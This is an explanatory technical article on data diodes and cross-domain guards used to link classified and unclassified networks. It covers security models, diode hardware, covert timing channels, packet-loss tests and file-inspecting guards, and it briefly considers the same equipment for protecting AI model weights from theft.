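# Data diodes and cross-domain guards for isolating high-sensitivity networks

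## Classified networks and why they are connected at all

A data diode is a device whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A guard is a device between two networks that passes only content that meets set rules, and it is designed to keep doing so under attack. Governments use both to connect networks that hold secrets to networks that do not. Some AI security researchers have proposed using the same equipment to protect the files that make up the most capable AI models.

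The classification system behind these devices predates the computers they protect. In 1940 President Roosevelt signed an order that let US officials mark information Restricted, Confidential or Secret, and President Truman later added Top Secret. According to the textbook chapter *Multilevel security* (Anderson, 2020), the original idea was that a leak of Secret information could cause deaths and a leak of Top Secret information could cause many. Officials hold clearances based on how thoroughly the government has vetted them, and may read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as its marking.

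Using a separate computer system for each classification level was awkward. Paul Karger, who worked for the US Air Force in the 1960s, described logging off a Confidential system, walking across a yard to another hut, showing a pass to an armed guard and logging on to a Secret system, more than a dozen times a day. One remedy was a single machine that held data at every level and kept the levels apart internally. The US Department of Defense spent several billion dollars researching this between about 1980 and 2005, but the idea largely fell out of favor, partly because most application software had to be rewritten to run on such machines. Anderson writes that as hardware became cheap, the preferred approach was to give each level its own network, built from ordinary commercial parts, and to put special equipment only where two networks meet.

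### Domains, sides and a reason to link them

Each such network is a security domain, meaning a network or system that one organisation runs under one security policy, such as one classification level. Engineers call the more sensitive of two domains the high side and the other the low side. A Secret network is the high side relative to the internet and the low side relative to a Top Secret network. If two networks have the same classification, as when two agencies each run a Secret network, the classification doesn't determine which is the high side. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a government guide, assigns the sides by ownership, so whoever runs the link treats their own network as the high side and every other network as the low side.

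Suppose a navy runs a chain of coastal radar stations. The stations are on an unclassified network because contractors maintain them and the coastguard uses the same radar data. At headquarters, a secret network combines the radar tracks with intercepted radio traffic to work out which of several hundred ships is carrying weapons. The tracks go stale within minutes, so they have to reach the secret network quickly. The ship's name and position then have to get from the secret network to the crew who will board it, who have no clearance and must not learn how headquarters identified the ship.

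The navy has two flows to manage, sensor data going up and a cleared report coming down. Real links follow the same pattern. The Australian guide lists bulk operational data entering a classified network, fixed-format messages between government and military systems, and audit records that many networks send to one central monitor. A dedicated office at the US National Security Agency (NSA) oversees this equipment for the whole US government. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* gives the general reason for such links, which is that information has to reach people across agency, national and classification boundaries.

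Some links between networks are unnecessary. From 1989 to 1999, Britain's Royal Air Force spent £500 million on a stores system for its 80 bases that would handle jet fuel at Restricted and nuclear bombs at Secret. Its engineers first built two databases with a one-way device between them. After the Cold War the classification rules eased, and almost all the remaining Secret information turned out to be static, such as operating manuals for the bombs. According to Anderson, the air force now keeps it on a CD in a safe. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise advises organisations to consider whether changing how they work would remove the need for a new link. The radar tracks do need a link, because they are useful only while they are current.

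### Two rules that point in opposite directions

The classic rule for secrecy in computers is that information must not flow from high to low. It comes from *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), in which Bell and LaPadula, two researchers at the MITRE Corporation, a contractor to the US Air Force, set out to define "security" and "compromise" exactly for a computer. Under the rule, a program may read only what is at or below its own level, which matches the existing rule for paper documents. The new restriction is that a program may write only to places at or above its own level.

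The second half is meant to stop a particular attack. Someone without a clearance writes a useful program with a hidden function and leaves it where a cleared colleague will run it. The program runs with the colleague's access, so it can legitimately read secret files and then copy them to a place its author can read. Checks on reading would not catch this because the reads are permitted. The rule therefore blocks the copying, regardless of what the user intends or the program contains.

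The rule for integrity, meaning protection against improper change, is the reverse of the rule for secrecy. Information must not flow from less trusted to more trusted parts of a system. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977) addresses sabotage instead of disclosure and gives the example of a database of transport routes. Everyone may read the database, including thousands of unimportant programs, but almost no one may alter it, because the army's logistics depend on its accuracy in a national emergency.

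Write S for a secrecy level and I for an integrity level, and let p be a program and f a file. The four conditions are then short:

- Secrecy: p may read f only if S(f) ≤ S(p), and may write f only if S(p) ≤ S(f).
- Integrity: p may read f only if I(p) ≤ I(f), and may write f only if I(f) ≤ I(p).

In the radar example, the headquarters network is the more secret and the more trusted of the two. The secrecy rule allows a headquarters program to read a radar track, because the track is less secret than the program. The integrity rule forbids it, because the track comes from a less trusted source and someone may have tampered with it. Writing the report down to the coastguard is allowed by the integrity rule but forbidden by the secrecy rule. Low-side programs can't read headquarters files under the secrecy rule or write them under the integrity rule. If both rules apply without exceptions,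 nothing may cross in either direction, which amounts to disconnecting the networks.

The conflict would vanish if a high-secrecy network were a low-integrity one. Biba gives a reason to think the two rankings usually match for people: someone trusted not to divulge information is unlikely to alter it maliciously. For data and machines, the rankings can differ. In an electricity utility, the state of the safety systems is not very secret, but a forged command to them could be a disaster. Only the integrity rule matters there, and a one-way link from the safety systems to the office satisfies it completely. A one-way link into a secret network fully satisfies the secrecy rule but does not address sabotage. Whether a diode secures a network therefore depends on which harm its owner fears and which way the device points.

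Where both harms matter, somebody has to make exceptions, and the secrecy model gained one within about a year. Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, a refinement of the original work, introduced "trustworthy subjects", programs that are exempt from the ban on writing down once someone has shown that they will not leak. Anderson's standard example is a word processor that helps an analyst scrub a Top Secret document until it is fit to circulate as Secret. The model does not cover how to build or protect such a program. This gap matters because the navy's report depends on the same step, called release, which is the decision that an item on the high side may go to the low side.

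The upward and downward flows are also less independent than they look. Alongside plain leaks and sabotage, the Australian Signals Directorate lists an attack that uses both flows. Malicious software travels up with the permitted data, collects secrets on the high side, and sends them back through the permitted return path. The hidden-function program works the same way on a shared machine. A navy that allows tracks up and reports down therefore has to defend the downward flow against whatever came in with the upward one.

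### Air gaps and carrying data by hand

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. The two rules, applied without exceptions, require an air gap. Military and intelligence networks, industrial control systems and some medical equipment rely on air gaps.

People use the term "air gap" loosely. The Australian guide describes a well-built link between domains as "maintaining the air gap" because the link blocks everything by default. In the strict sense, the navy's headquarters stops being air-gapped once it receives its first radar track over a wire, even if the wire runs through a diode and no data can go back. The strict sense is more useful because it keeps the question of whether a network is connected separate from whether it is safe.

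People on an air-gapped network still need data from outside, at the very least software updates, and they usually carry it in by hand on removable media such as USB sticks and discs. The Australian Signals Directorate treats this as a temporary connection that bridges the gap for as long as the exchange lasts. An attacker cannot use such a connection at will, and the high side is less exposed the rest of the time. But a stick comes with no content checks, detailed log or proof of origin unless the organisation adds them, and attackers have crossed air gaps this way in publicly known cases. Hand-carried discs also suit the air force's bomb manuals far better than live data such as the radar tracks, which would need a courier every few minutes.

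### What the devices enforce

Five kinds of equipment are used at these boundaries, and vendors' descriptions blur the differences between them. It helps to separate what each kind enforces from what its owner has to take on trust.

A firewall controls which machines may connect to which others, and for which services. Its owner trusts the firewall's own software and trusts that whatever travels inside a permitted connection is harmless. That trust is reasonable between two office networks, but Australia does not accept a firewall alone for its most highly classified networks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026) requires a cross-domain solution for any connection between a SECRET or TOP SECRET network and another security domain. A cross-domain solution is approved equipment that moves data between security domains or gives access across them.

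A data diode enforces only the direction in which data flows. It does not check content, so it passes corrupted files as easily as sound ones. The owner has to trust the hardware and trust the technician to have installed it the right way round, but does not have to trust any judgement about content.

A guard enforces rules about content. It extracts the data from the incoming session, checks it, and sends on only what passes. The owner has to trust much more than with a diode: the checking software, the people who wrote its rules and, where a person approves each item, that person's attention. In return, the guard can release one report to a lower-classification network and hold back another, which no diode can do.

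A transfer solution is a complete system for moving data between domains, usually built from the other parts. For two-way traffic, the Australian guide describes a common design with two diodes, one upward and one downward, each placed among servers that run filters suited to that direction. The owner trusts the arrangement as a whole, and above all that no path bypasses the filters. *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025), from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), requires physically separate upward and downward paths, each with a diode, for two-way links from networks at Confidential and above to less classified ones. It also bars any direct flow from a SECRET network to an UNCLASSIFIED one, so a New Zealand navy could not send its report to the coastguard in a single hop.

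An access solution lets one person see and work in several domains from one desk, as Karger wanted, without moving files between them. Software keeps each domain's windows separate on the screen, and the owner has to trust both that software and the user, who could type a secret into the wrong window. The user needs a clearance for the highest domain on display. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts opening a window into a low-side network from a high-side machine, but rules out the reverse for classified systems because a compromised low-side machine could capture whatever is on its screen and issue its own commands.

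Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now describes cross-domain architecture as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves, according to Digital Watch's summary, *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) rejects the idea of a single appliance that sits between two networks and eliminates risk. The change is partly one of vocabulary, but like the two rules, it emphasizes particular flows and the harm each could do.

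### Model weights as something to protect

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Software combines them with a user's input to compute the model's output, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

They closely resemble a classified file in one respect. If someone steals a single complete copy, the loss is total, because the developer cannot recall it and the thief does not need to return for more. The secrecy rule exists to prevent this kind of harm.

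Model weights take up far more space than a typical document. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, about as much as 300 million pages of plain text. Nobody can memorise that much data the way a spy can memorise the gist of a report.

The other difference is how often the secret is used. The air force could lock its manuals in a safe because hardly anyone needed them on a given day. A developer that sells access to a model has to run its weights around the clock, for customers it has never vetted. Every request violates the integrity rule by sending data from a less trusted system to a more trusted one. The answer then violates the secrecy rule, because it is computed from the secret weights and sent to someone without a clearance.

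## How a data diode makes a link one-way

Ordinary fibre-optic equipment joins two machines with two strands of glass, one for each direction. Each strand has a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. A data diode uses only one of these strands. The receiving machine may still contain a light source, but no glass connects it to the sending side, so software cannot use it to send data back.

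### The missing fibre

In *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, Stevens (1999) of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO) described a design that uses only off-the-shelf parts. Each side has a transceiver, which turns electrical signals into light and back and has separate transmit and receive sockets. To send data from the low side to the high side, one fibre runs from the low side's transmit socket to the high side's receive socket. Anyone can check the direction by looking at the cables.

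A transceiver normally will not send until light reaches its own receive socket, because darkness there usually means a broken link. Stevens therefore put a third transceiver beside the sender, solely to shine a steady signal into that socket. Gleeson and Donovan describe a similar build from spare parts at Australia's nuclear research organisation in *Building and Breaking the Protection Provided by an Optical Data Diode*. They advise mounting or powering the third unit on the sending side, since otherwise it could become a return path.

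Gleeson and Donovan also had to turn off features that assume two-way traffic. Their equipment could not finish negotiating a speed, and one protective function shut down any link it found to be one-way. The sender could not look up which machine held a given address, so the engineers entered the addresses by hand.

Copper cable is less suitable than fibre for a diode. In a modern copper network card, the same pins may either send or receive, and the card can swap their roles automatically, so nobody can tell by looking which role a pin has. A fibre transceiver usually has visibly separate circuits for sending and receiving. Some fibre units do both through a single component over one strand, and Stevens rules those out.

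### A proxy at each end

Most network software relies on replies. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries most web pages, email and file transfers, opens a connection with a three-message handshake in which one machine sends a connection request, the other accepts it, and the first confirms. The receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives, and the sender resends whatever goes unacknowledged. Across a diode, the handshake stalls after its first message because the reply cannot get back.

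The usual solution is to put a proxy, a computer that stands in for the distant machine, at each end of the fibre. Chan and Zhou (2022), in *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid*, describe the arrangement for the control systems of an electricity grid:

1. The sending device opens an ordinary TCP session with the proxy on its own side, which answers as the real destination would.
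2. That proxy acknowledges the data, takes out the payload and repackages it, adding encryption or error correction if the owner wants them.
3. The payload crosses the fibre under a protocol that needs no replies, normally the User Datagram Protocol (UDP).
4. The proxy on the far side opens a new TCP session with the real destination and delivers the payload.
5. The destination's acknowledgements go back to the far proxy and no further.

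A protocol break ends a session at the boundary and starts a new one beyond it, so that only the payload crosses. The acknowledgement the sending device receives therefore comes from the nearby proxy and confirms only that the proxy has the data. If the receiver at naval headquarters crashed, the radar stations would go on recording every track as delivered.

Vendors use the word "diode" for both the bare one-way connection and the whole assembly. Scott (2015), in *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, uses "data diode" only for the bare connection and calls a product with a computer on each side a "unidirectional gateway". The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists diodes as a technology for both one-way flow control and protocol termination. The distinction is worth keeping because the one-way property comes entirely from the hardware. The proxies on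 each side make the link useful, but a bug in one cannot reverse the flow.

### Early research and products

Stevens traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Fred Cohen, who called the device a "digital diode". Much of the early engineering was Australian. According to DST Group's history *Starlight*, Mark Anderson was the principal inventor in 1992 of a system that let people at secure computers use insecure networks such as the internet. DST Group's predecessor, DSTO, licensed the system to industry in 1996, and by October 2002 more than 4,500 of the devices were in daily use worldwide. One of the products later received the highest grade in an international security evaluation. Das, Williams and Chase (1999), in *Secure Database Data Transfer with Starlight*, applied the system to databases at different classifications. Databases are difficult, as Stevens also noted, because commercial products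 usually synchronize two copies by exchanging messages in both directions. Over a diode, the sending side has to record each change and send it for the other side to replay.

In the United States, the idea came out of arms control. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes how Curt Nilsen, a manager there, wanted to give the same unclassified monitoring data to people on classified and unclassified computers. Nilsen sent it from a light-emitting diode to a photodetector. A later version ran at 155 megabits per second, and Owl Computing Technologies licensed the design.

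### Why acknowledgements are a channel

The US Naval Research Laboratory instead kept a narrow return path. In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) wanted low-side senders to know their messages had arrived, but even an acknowledgement with no content carries information in its timing.

Suppose a hostile program on the high side has an accomplice on the low side. The accomplice sends a harmless message up and times the acknowledgement. The hostile program delays the acknowledgement by T to send a 0 and by 2T to send a 1. Inspecting the contents of the acknowledgements would not reveal these bits. Security engineers call this a covert channel, a way to communicate through something its designers did not intend to carry messages.

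Kang and Moskowitz worked out how much such a channel can carry. Let N(k) be the number of different strings of 0s and 1s that take exactly time k to send. Every string ends either in a 0, which took T, or in a 1, which took 2T, so

N(k) = N(k − T) + N(k − 2T).

If a hostile program signals by choosing between delays of T and 2T, the number of different strings it can send grows like the Fibonacci numbers. In a period of 10T it can choose among 89 strings, or about 6.5 bits. Over long periods the capacity approaches log₂((1 + √5)/2)/T, or about 0.69/T bits per unit of time. Adding longer delays such as 3T and 4T raises it towards a limit of 1/T. If T is one millisecond, the channel carries roughly 700 to 1,000 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key in under half a second.

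Their device, the pump, sits between the two networks and holds a queue of up to n messages. It acknowledges each message once it has stored it, without waiting for the high side to read it. As long as the queue has room, the timing of acknowledgements reveals nothing about the high side. But if the hostile program stops reading until the queue is full, the pump can accept a new message only when the program removes an old one, which reopens the channel.

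The pump therefore adds a random delay to each acknowledgement, and bases the average delay on the high side's recent response times. A hostile program that reads slowly to keep the queue full also slows every later acknowledgement, and therefore its own signalling. The random delay has no upper limit in principle, because with a fixed maximum the program could wait longer than the maximum and signal without noise.

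Kang and Moskowitz conclude that the pump cuts the worst-case capacity by a factor of n, the number of messages the queue can hold. With a queue of 100 messages, the one-millisecond channel falls from 1,000 bits per second to 10, and sending the encryption key through it takes about 26 seconds. For an attacker who signals only by shifting the average response time, they call a full analysis "quite complicated" and argue only informally that the bound still holds.

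Stevens describes the data diode as the limiting case of a pump, in which the capacity for acknowledgements is zero. Even a very good pump leaks short secrets such as keys and passwords, so an owner who fears losing them has to give up acknowledgements altogether.

### The cost of having no return path

Without acknowledgements, the sender cannot detect that a packet has been lost. A 1 GB file splits into about 714,000 packets of 1,400 bytes. If each packet independently has a probability p of being lost, the chance that all N packets arrive is (1 − p)^N, or approximately e^(−pN). If p is one in a million, that chance is 49%, so about half of these files arrive incomplete.

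The sender can protect against lost packets by sending every packet more than once or by using forward error correction, which adds repair packets computed from the data. In the simplest scheme, one repair packet holds the bit-by-bit sum of a hundred data packets. If one of the hundred is missing, the receiver recovers it by subtracting the other 99 from the sum. Stronger codes add several repair packets to each group and can rebuild it if the number of missing packets does not exceed the number of repair packets.

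The following figures apply to the same 1 GB file, with independent losses:

| Loss rate | What the sender does | Extra traffic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | sends each packet once | none | 49% of files arrive whole |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | sends each packet twice | 100% | about 1 file in 1.4 million fails |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | adds 1 repair packet per 100 | 1% | about 1 file in 28,000 fails |
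| 1 in 1,000 | sends each packet once | none | practically every file fails |
| 1 in 1,000 | sends each packet twice | 100% | 49% of files arrive whole |
| 1 in 1,000 | sends each packet three times | 200% | about 1 file in 1,400 fails |
| 1 in 1,000 | adds 5 repair packets per 100 | 5% | about 1 file in 95,000 fails |

On the worse link, five repair packets per hundred do far better than sending everything three times, for a fortieth of the extra traffic.

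When these measures fail, a person has to intervene. Stevens's prototype gave every file and email a serial number so that software on the high side could list any gaps. Someone then passed the list to the low side, which resent the missing items. Stevens specified that the list should not be passed electronically, because an automatic request would reopen a covert channel.

### Testing a $70 diode

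The table assumes that losses are independent, but on a real diode they are not. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) reports losses measured on a diode built for about $70, whereas some commercial products cost more than $100,000. The diode consisted of two media converters, which join copper network cable to fibre, and a fibre splitter. The splitter sent the sender's light both to the receiver and back into the sender's own receive socket, so the diode did not need a third transceiver. Electrical tape covered the receiver's transmit socket.

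They connected the diode first to two small PCs running Linux and then to two Mac minis. Each trial sent one gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data and compared checksums, which are short fingerprints of the data, from both sides. They ran 10,000 trials for each configuration of each program. For the main comparisons, they used only settings a program can choose without administrator rights, so the findings would also be useful for phones.

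Three of the programs already existed. Netcat is a general tool for sending data between machines and has no protection against loss. UDPcast and lidi, a tool from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, both use forward error correction. Story and den Besten also wrote two programs, a bare test program with a 44-line core and a fuller one called pydiode.

Only 93.89% of netcat's transfers succeeded. In the Linux experiments with the test program, 99.99% of the missing packets had crossed the fibre and reached the receiving computer, but the program there was reading packets too slowly. The operating system holds incoming packets in a small area of memory and drops any that arrive when it is full. This overflow occurred in all but eight of 18,484 failed transfers.

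All other causes together accounted for the loss of about one packet in 50 million. At that rate, a 1 GB file sent once would arrive whole nearly 99% of the time. The cheap optical link was therefore much more reliable than the link in the calculation above, which loses one packet in a million. Most of the losses came from ordinary software at the receiving end.

The most effective fix was to split the receiving program's work between separate threads, one only reading from the network and another writing to the output. With the sender limited to 500 megabits per second, 32.62% of transfers succeeded when a single thread did both jobs, and all succeeded when writing had its own thread. Stevens had suggested slowing the sender if the receiver could not keep up. This helped the divided program but hurt the single-threaded one, whose success rate was 99.61% at full speed and fell as the sender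 slowed.

Overflow also explains why losses come in clusters. While the memory is full, every packet that arrives is dropped, so consecutive packets are lost. On the Macs, the failed transfers with the larger memory area lost between 13 and 80 packets in a row. Sending each packet twice in immediate succession gives little protection, because the same overflow drops both copies. The table's figure of one failure in 1.4 million applies only if the two copies are lost independently, which is not the case when losses are clustered.

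Pydiode handles packet loss by sending a block of 100 packets and then repeating the whole block, so the two copies of any packet are 100 places apart. It can survive the loss of up to 100 packets in a row. This margin is narrow, because the test program lost 109 packets close together in one of the rare incidents on Linux that overflow did not cause.

Clustered losses hurt error correction in the same way, because the missing packets tend to come from one group. At its default of 2% repair data, lidi failed in 0.71% of transfers. It stopped failing only when Story and den Besten raised the share to 50%, ten times the share calculated for independent losses on a link that dropped one packet in a thousand.

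The results on Linux were:

| Program | Success rate before tuning | Fastest setting with no failures | Average time for that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | 93.89% | none found | – |
| UDPcast | 77–83% without error correction | 25% repair packets, 750 Mbit/s limit | 3.98 s |
| lidi | 99.29% | 50% repair data | 1.61 s |
| pydiode | 100% | every block twice, no speed limit | 2.35 s |

The bare test program's time was 2.45 seconds without error correction, which supports the advice to prevent losses before trying to repair them.

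The receiving program has to process whatever the other side sends, so an attacker there can exploit its bugs. Pydiode has 1,887 lines of code and UDPcast has 7,709. Lidi, the fastest program, has 3,592 lines of its own but relies on outside libraries with another 887,355, so it is by far the hardest to audit.

The 10,000 consecutive successes in these tests are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. Sending a terabyte takes 8,000 such transfers, so two or three would fail at that rate. The Mac minis also crashed after 35 to 71 hours of continuous sending. Vendors of expensive diodes do not publish reliability figures, so it is unknown whether their products do better.

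### The guarantee and its conditions

A diode guarantees that no data passes from the receiving network to the sending network, even if an attacker controls all the software on both. A firewall cannot guarantee this because it is itself software. A diode does not guarantee that data will reach the receiving network or that the data is harmless. Its one-way guarantee also depends on three conditions.

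A diode makes a link one-way only if no other path leads from the receiving network back to the sending one. In Story and den Besten's laboratory, an ordinary network cable also ran between the two PCs, so that one could control the other during the tests. The cable did no harm in an experiment about packet loss, but in a military installation it would make the diode pointless.

The hardware has to be sound. Stevens reduces this to checking that no fibre runs from the receiving side's transmit socket to the sending side, and that nobody has replaced the receiver's light sensor with a part that can also emit light. Nilsen likewise calls the link completely one-way unless the photodetector starts emitting light.

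The last condition is that nobody tampers with the installation afterwards. An intruder or a careless technician can quickly plug in a second fibre or run a cable around the device. Stevens therefore recommends physical protection for the diode. The one-way guarantee depends on such protection, for example a locked cabinet, as much as on the missing fibre.

### Pointing up, pointing out, and pointing both ways

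The navy's radar link needs a diode that passes data only from the low side to the high side, which prevents leaks but still allows sabotage. Stevens warns that imported code could destroy or alter data on the high side, or overload the system, although it could not send anything back. A virus might, for example, delete the track of an important ship. Stevens suggests filtering out packets that do not belong to the diode's own software, checking incoming files for viruses and, if necessary, forbidding staff to run any imported program. These measures rely on software and rules, and they offer much less certainty than the physical absence of a return fibre.

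In a power plant, the diode usually lets data out but not in. Chan and Zhou note that many control devices in electricity grids are decades old and will execute any correctly formed command, including a forged one that trips a circuit breaker. An outward diode lets the utility collect readings from these devices but blocks commands from coming in through the link. Gleeson and Donovan describe the same arrangement at OPAL, an Australian research reactor. Scientists who use its neutron beams need readings from the control system to correct their calculations, but the control system must not accept anything from their network.

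The outward diode does not keep the plant's data secret, since malicious software inside the plant could send out everything it found. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), part of New Zealand's government security manual, recommends monitoring the volume of data that crosses a diode, because a sudden change may be a sign of an attack. This would detect the theft of a large amount of data more readily than the theft of a password.

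Gleeson and Donovan also showed how an attacker could compromise a network behind an outward diode even when the diode works correctly. They built a small device that could be hidden inside a computer on its way to the plant and receive commands by radio. An attacker who also controlled the outer network could then send instructions in by radio and read the results sent out through the diode. The diode still blocked inbound traffic, but the radio link provided a way around it. The same device would work against a fully air-gapped network, but the attacker would also have to find a way to get the results out.

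A plant behind an outward diode also cannot be run from outside. If analysts in the office want to change a setting, they have to tell someone in the control room. Chan and Zhou consider this too restrictive for some modern grids. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees US reactors, has noted that future plants may adopt remote access and autonomous operation, which could jeopardize the current approach of defending the perimeter.

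Adding a second diode that points the other way makes the pair a two-way link. Some vendors offer this; Forcepoint, for example, advertises that its diode product "can also be configured for bi-directional use". Each device still carries data in only one direction, but neither is the only path between the networks, as it must be to keep the link one-way. An attacker can therefore send malicious software into the sensitive network and bring secrets out at the full speed of the line, rather than at the pump's few bits per second.

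Splitting the traffic still has some value. GCSB argues that separate incoming and outgoing paths make it much harder for an attacker to use one path both to launch an attack and to extract information. The proxies also break every session, so an attacker cannot simply open a connection and type commands. Chan and Zhou nevertheless call it "highly uncertain" whether a diode with a reverse channel keeps its advantages over a firewall. Their doubt is justified, because the physical argument no longer applies once data can flow both ways, and keeping the secrets in depends on the software that inspects the downward traffic.

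## How a guard inspects and releases data

On the navy's link, a guard inspects the downward traffic using rules the navy wrote beforehand. In *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Department of Defense briefing, Adam (2024) says that a firewall closes doors, while a cross-domain solution, such as this guard, opens a few that are normally closed.

### One item, step by step

Products differ in the order and number of their steps, but a typical guard handles an item like this:

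1. End the session. The guard checks that the sender may use the link and takes out the payload, with the same protocol break that the proxies around a diode perform.
2. Identify the format. The guard works out what kind of file or message it has from the content, because anyone can rename a file. If the sender encrypted the payload, the guard has to decrypt it or refuse it.
3. Parse the item. A parser is software that splits data into its parts, such as the fields of a message or the paragraphs and pictures of a document.
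4. Check every part against a schema, a machine-readable description of a valid item. A schema might limit one field to four digits, for example.
5. Check labels and forbidden terms. The guard compares the item's classification marking with the level of the destination, and searches the text for words that should never leave, such as code names.
6. Build a clean copy. The guard writes a new item from the values it has checked and leaves the original behind.
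7. Send doubtful cases to a person. A reviewer who knows the subject approves or rejects the item.
8. Log the decision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends recording who authorised a transfer, what moved, where it came from and went to, and when, why and how it moved.
9. Pass the copy on. The guard opens a new session on the far side and delivers it.

A guard does not release an item that fails a check. When staff export data by hand, the Australian rules require them to quarantine anything that fails until someone has reviewed it. If part of the guard fails, the Australian Signals Directorate expects the channel to close so that no traffic passes unchecked.

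### A position report

How much these steps achieve depends on the data. Suppose the navy's report has six fields, and the schema restricts each of them:

| Field | What the schema allows |
|---|---|
| Label | the word UNCLASSIFIED |
| Report number | four digits, 0000 to 9999 |
| Ship | one entry from a public register |
| Time | hours, minutes and seconds, within the past hour |
| Latitude | degrees and minutes, to three decimal places, within the patrol area |
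| Longitude | degrees and minutes, to three decimal places, within the patrol area |

The guard can check the format of a six-field report without judgement. It rejects a report that has a letter in the number field, a seventh field, or stray bytes at the end. An analyst cannot accidentally add "we heard this on their radio", because no field accepts a sentence.

Bratus argues that the schema must cover the relationships between fields as well as each field separately. The argument, in *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, draws on lessons from SafeDocs, a research programme at the US defence research agency DARPA. If a message declares one length for a block of data and a greater length for an item inside it, a program may reserve memory based on the first length and then copy data based on the second, overwriting whatever is stored next to it. In the navy's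 report, a latitude and a longitude can each be within range and still put the ship on dry land. A good schema would catch that error, as well as a reported movement of 200 miles in ten minutes.

Any program at headquarters can label a report UNCLASSIFIED, so some guards also require a digital signature from the office that approved the release. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. It proves who approved the report, but the approval may still be wrong.

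With these checks, the guard can account for every character in the report, but it cannot determine whether the ship is really there or why headquarters sent one permitted value instead of another.

### A document with a photograph

Now suppose headquarters wants to send a two-page briefing about the ship, written in a word processor and illustrated with a photograph. A modern word-processor file is a compressed archive of smaller files that hold the text, the styles, the author's name, any comments and tracked changes, and the picture. The picture has its own format and may include when and where it was taken, or a preview that still shows what someone later cropped out.

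The guard can confirm that each of these parts is well formed. But its schema has to allow free text and a photograph, since the briefing consists of them, and nobody can list all the acceptable sentences. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classes human language, images, audio and video as unstructured data. The structure of such data is little help in writing rules about how sensitive its content is. Vendors build their products around the same distinction between structured and unstructured data. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions* describes sending fixed-format messages through a simple series of filters and handling complex content separately.

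A list of forbidden words helps when an analyst pastes in the wrong paragraph, but someone can get around it by misspelling a code name, replacing it with a harmless-looking phrase, or putting the words in a photograph. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that such lists will not stop a deliberate leak on their own.

Files often contain hidden data, even when they come from organisations that should know to remove it. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (2021) examined 39,664 PDFs that security agencies had published online. The agencies had sanitised only 24% of them, and only 8% reached the highest of the study's four levels. These figures reflect people's habits more than they do guards, but they show how much hidden data a guard may have to remove.

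Even a technically clean file can contain sensitive material, or material that the sender has no authority to release, as the consultancy Logiq points out. The guard can establish that the briefing is a valid document with no comments or tracked changes, but judging whether its second paragraph reveals how headquarters identified the ship requires understanding the text.

The more complex the data, the harder it is to be confident in the checks, so the Australian Signals Directorate treats the choice of permitted data types as an important part of the specification. The navy could refuse word-processor files and have analysts send plain text with a separate image.

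### Taking files apart and rebuilding them

If the navy allows the briefing, the guard has to inspect everything inside it. It does this by recursive decomposition, which means taking a file apart, then taking apart whatever it contains, until only simple pieces remain. The guard opens the file, identifies the format of each part as it would for a newly arrived file, and sends the part to the filter for that format. If the briefing contains a spreadsheet with a chart, the guard opens the spreadsheet and then the chart.

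A guard needs limits on unpacking files, because an attacker can nest archives hundreds deep or make a small archive that expands until it fills the disk. NIST asks organisations to restrict how deeply files may be embedded in one another and to prohibit any level of embedding that their inspection tools cannot handle.

Content disarm and reconstruction software takes a file apart, discards whatever does not fit the format's specification, and builds a new file from the rest. The new file should convey the same information in different bytes, so that an attack that depends on the exact bytes no longer works. Unlike antivirus software, this software does not have to recognise an attack. If the navy's rules forbid macros (small programs inside documents), it leaves them all out, harmful or not. The Australian Signals Directorate considers this kind of neutralisation more effective than detecting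 malware.

*On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) gives a simple example involving polyglots, which are files valid in more than one format. One program may open a polyglot as a picture and another as something else. The researchers first tried rules that search image files for foreign content. They then wrote a tool called ImSan, which loads the image and writes it to a new file without its metadata. The new file leaves out anything that was before the image, after it or in its comment areas.

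Reconstructing a file removes what isn't needed to display it, but an attacker can still hide data in what remains. ImSan, for example, has to keep the picture itself. If someone has encoded data in slight variations of colour, the new file may preserve them, particularly if it stores every pixel exactly.

Bratus objects to a cruder form of cleaning, in which software scans for dangerous sequences and changes them into harmless ones. Attackers can get around such filters or use them to turn harmless input into harmful input. For example, if a filter deletes a forbidden word from the middle of a longer string, the two ends may join to form the same word again. These filters are unreliable because the validity of a complex message usually depends on the whole message, not on a few suspicious bytes.

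Full reconstruction largely avoids this problem because it parses the entire file before writing anything. The Australian and DARPA advice still differs on malformed input. The Australian Signals Directorate describes removing the faulty parts and rebuilding the rest, while Bratus would reject any file that deviates from the format. Bratus's rule is clearly better for the position report, because a correctly working program should not produce a malformed one. For documents from many different word processors, the same rule would probably block many legitimate files.

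### Dividing the work between two machines

Opening a word-processor file takes complicated software, which must handle hostile data before any check on the contents can run. One response is to assume that an attacker will eventually take over this software, and to place a simpler machine behind it. Everfox, which sells such products, describes a design for PDF files. One machine opens the PDF and writes a description of its contents. A second machine receives only this description and builds a new PDF from it.

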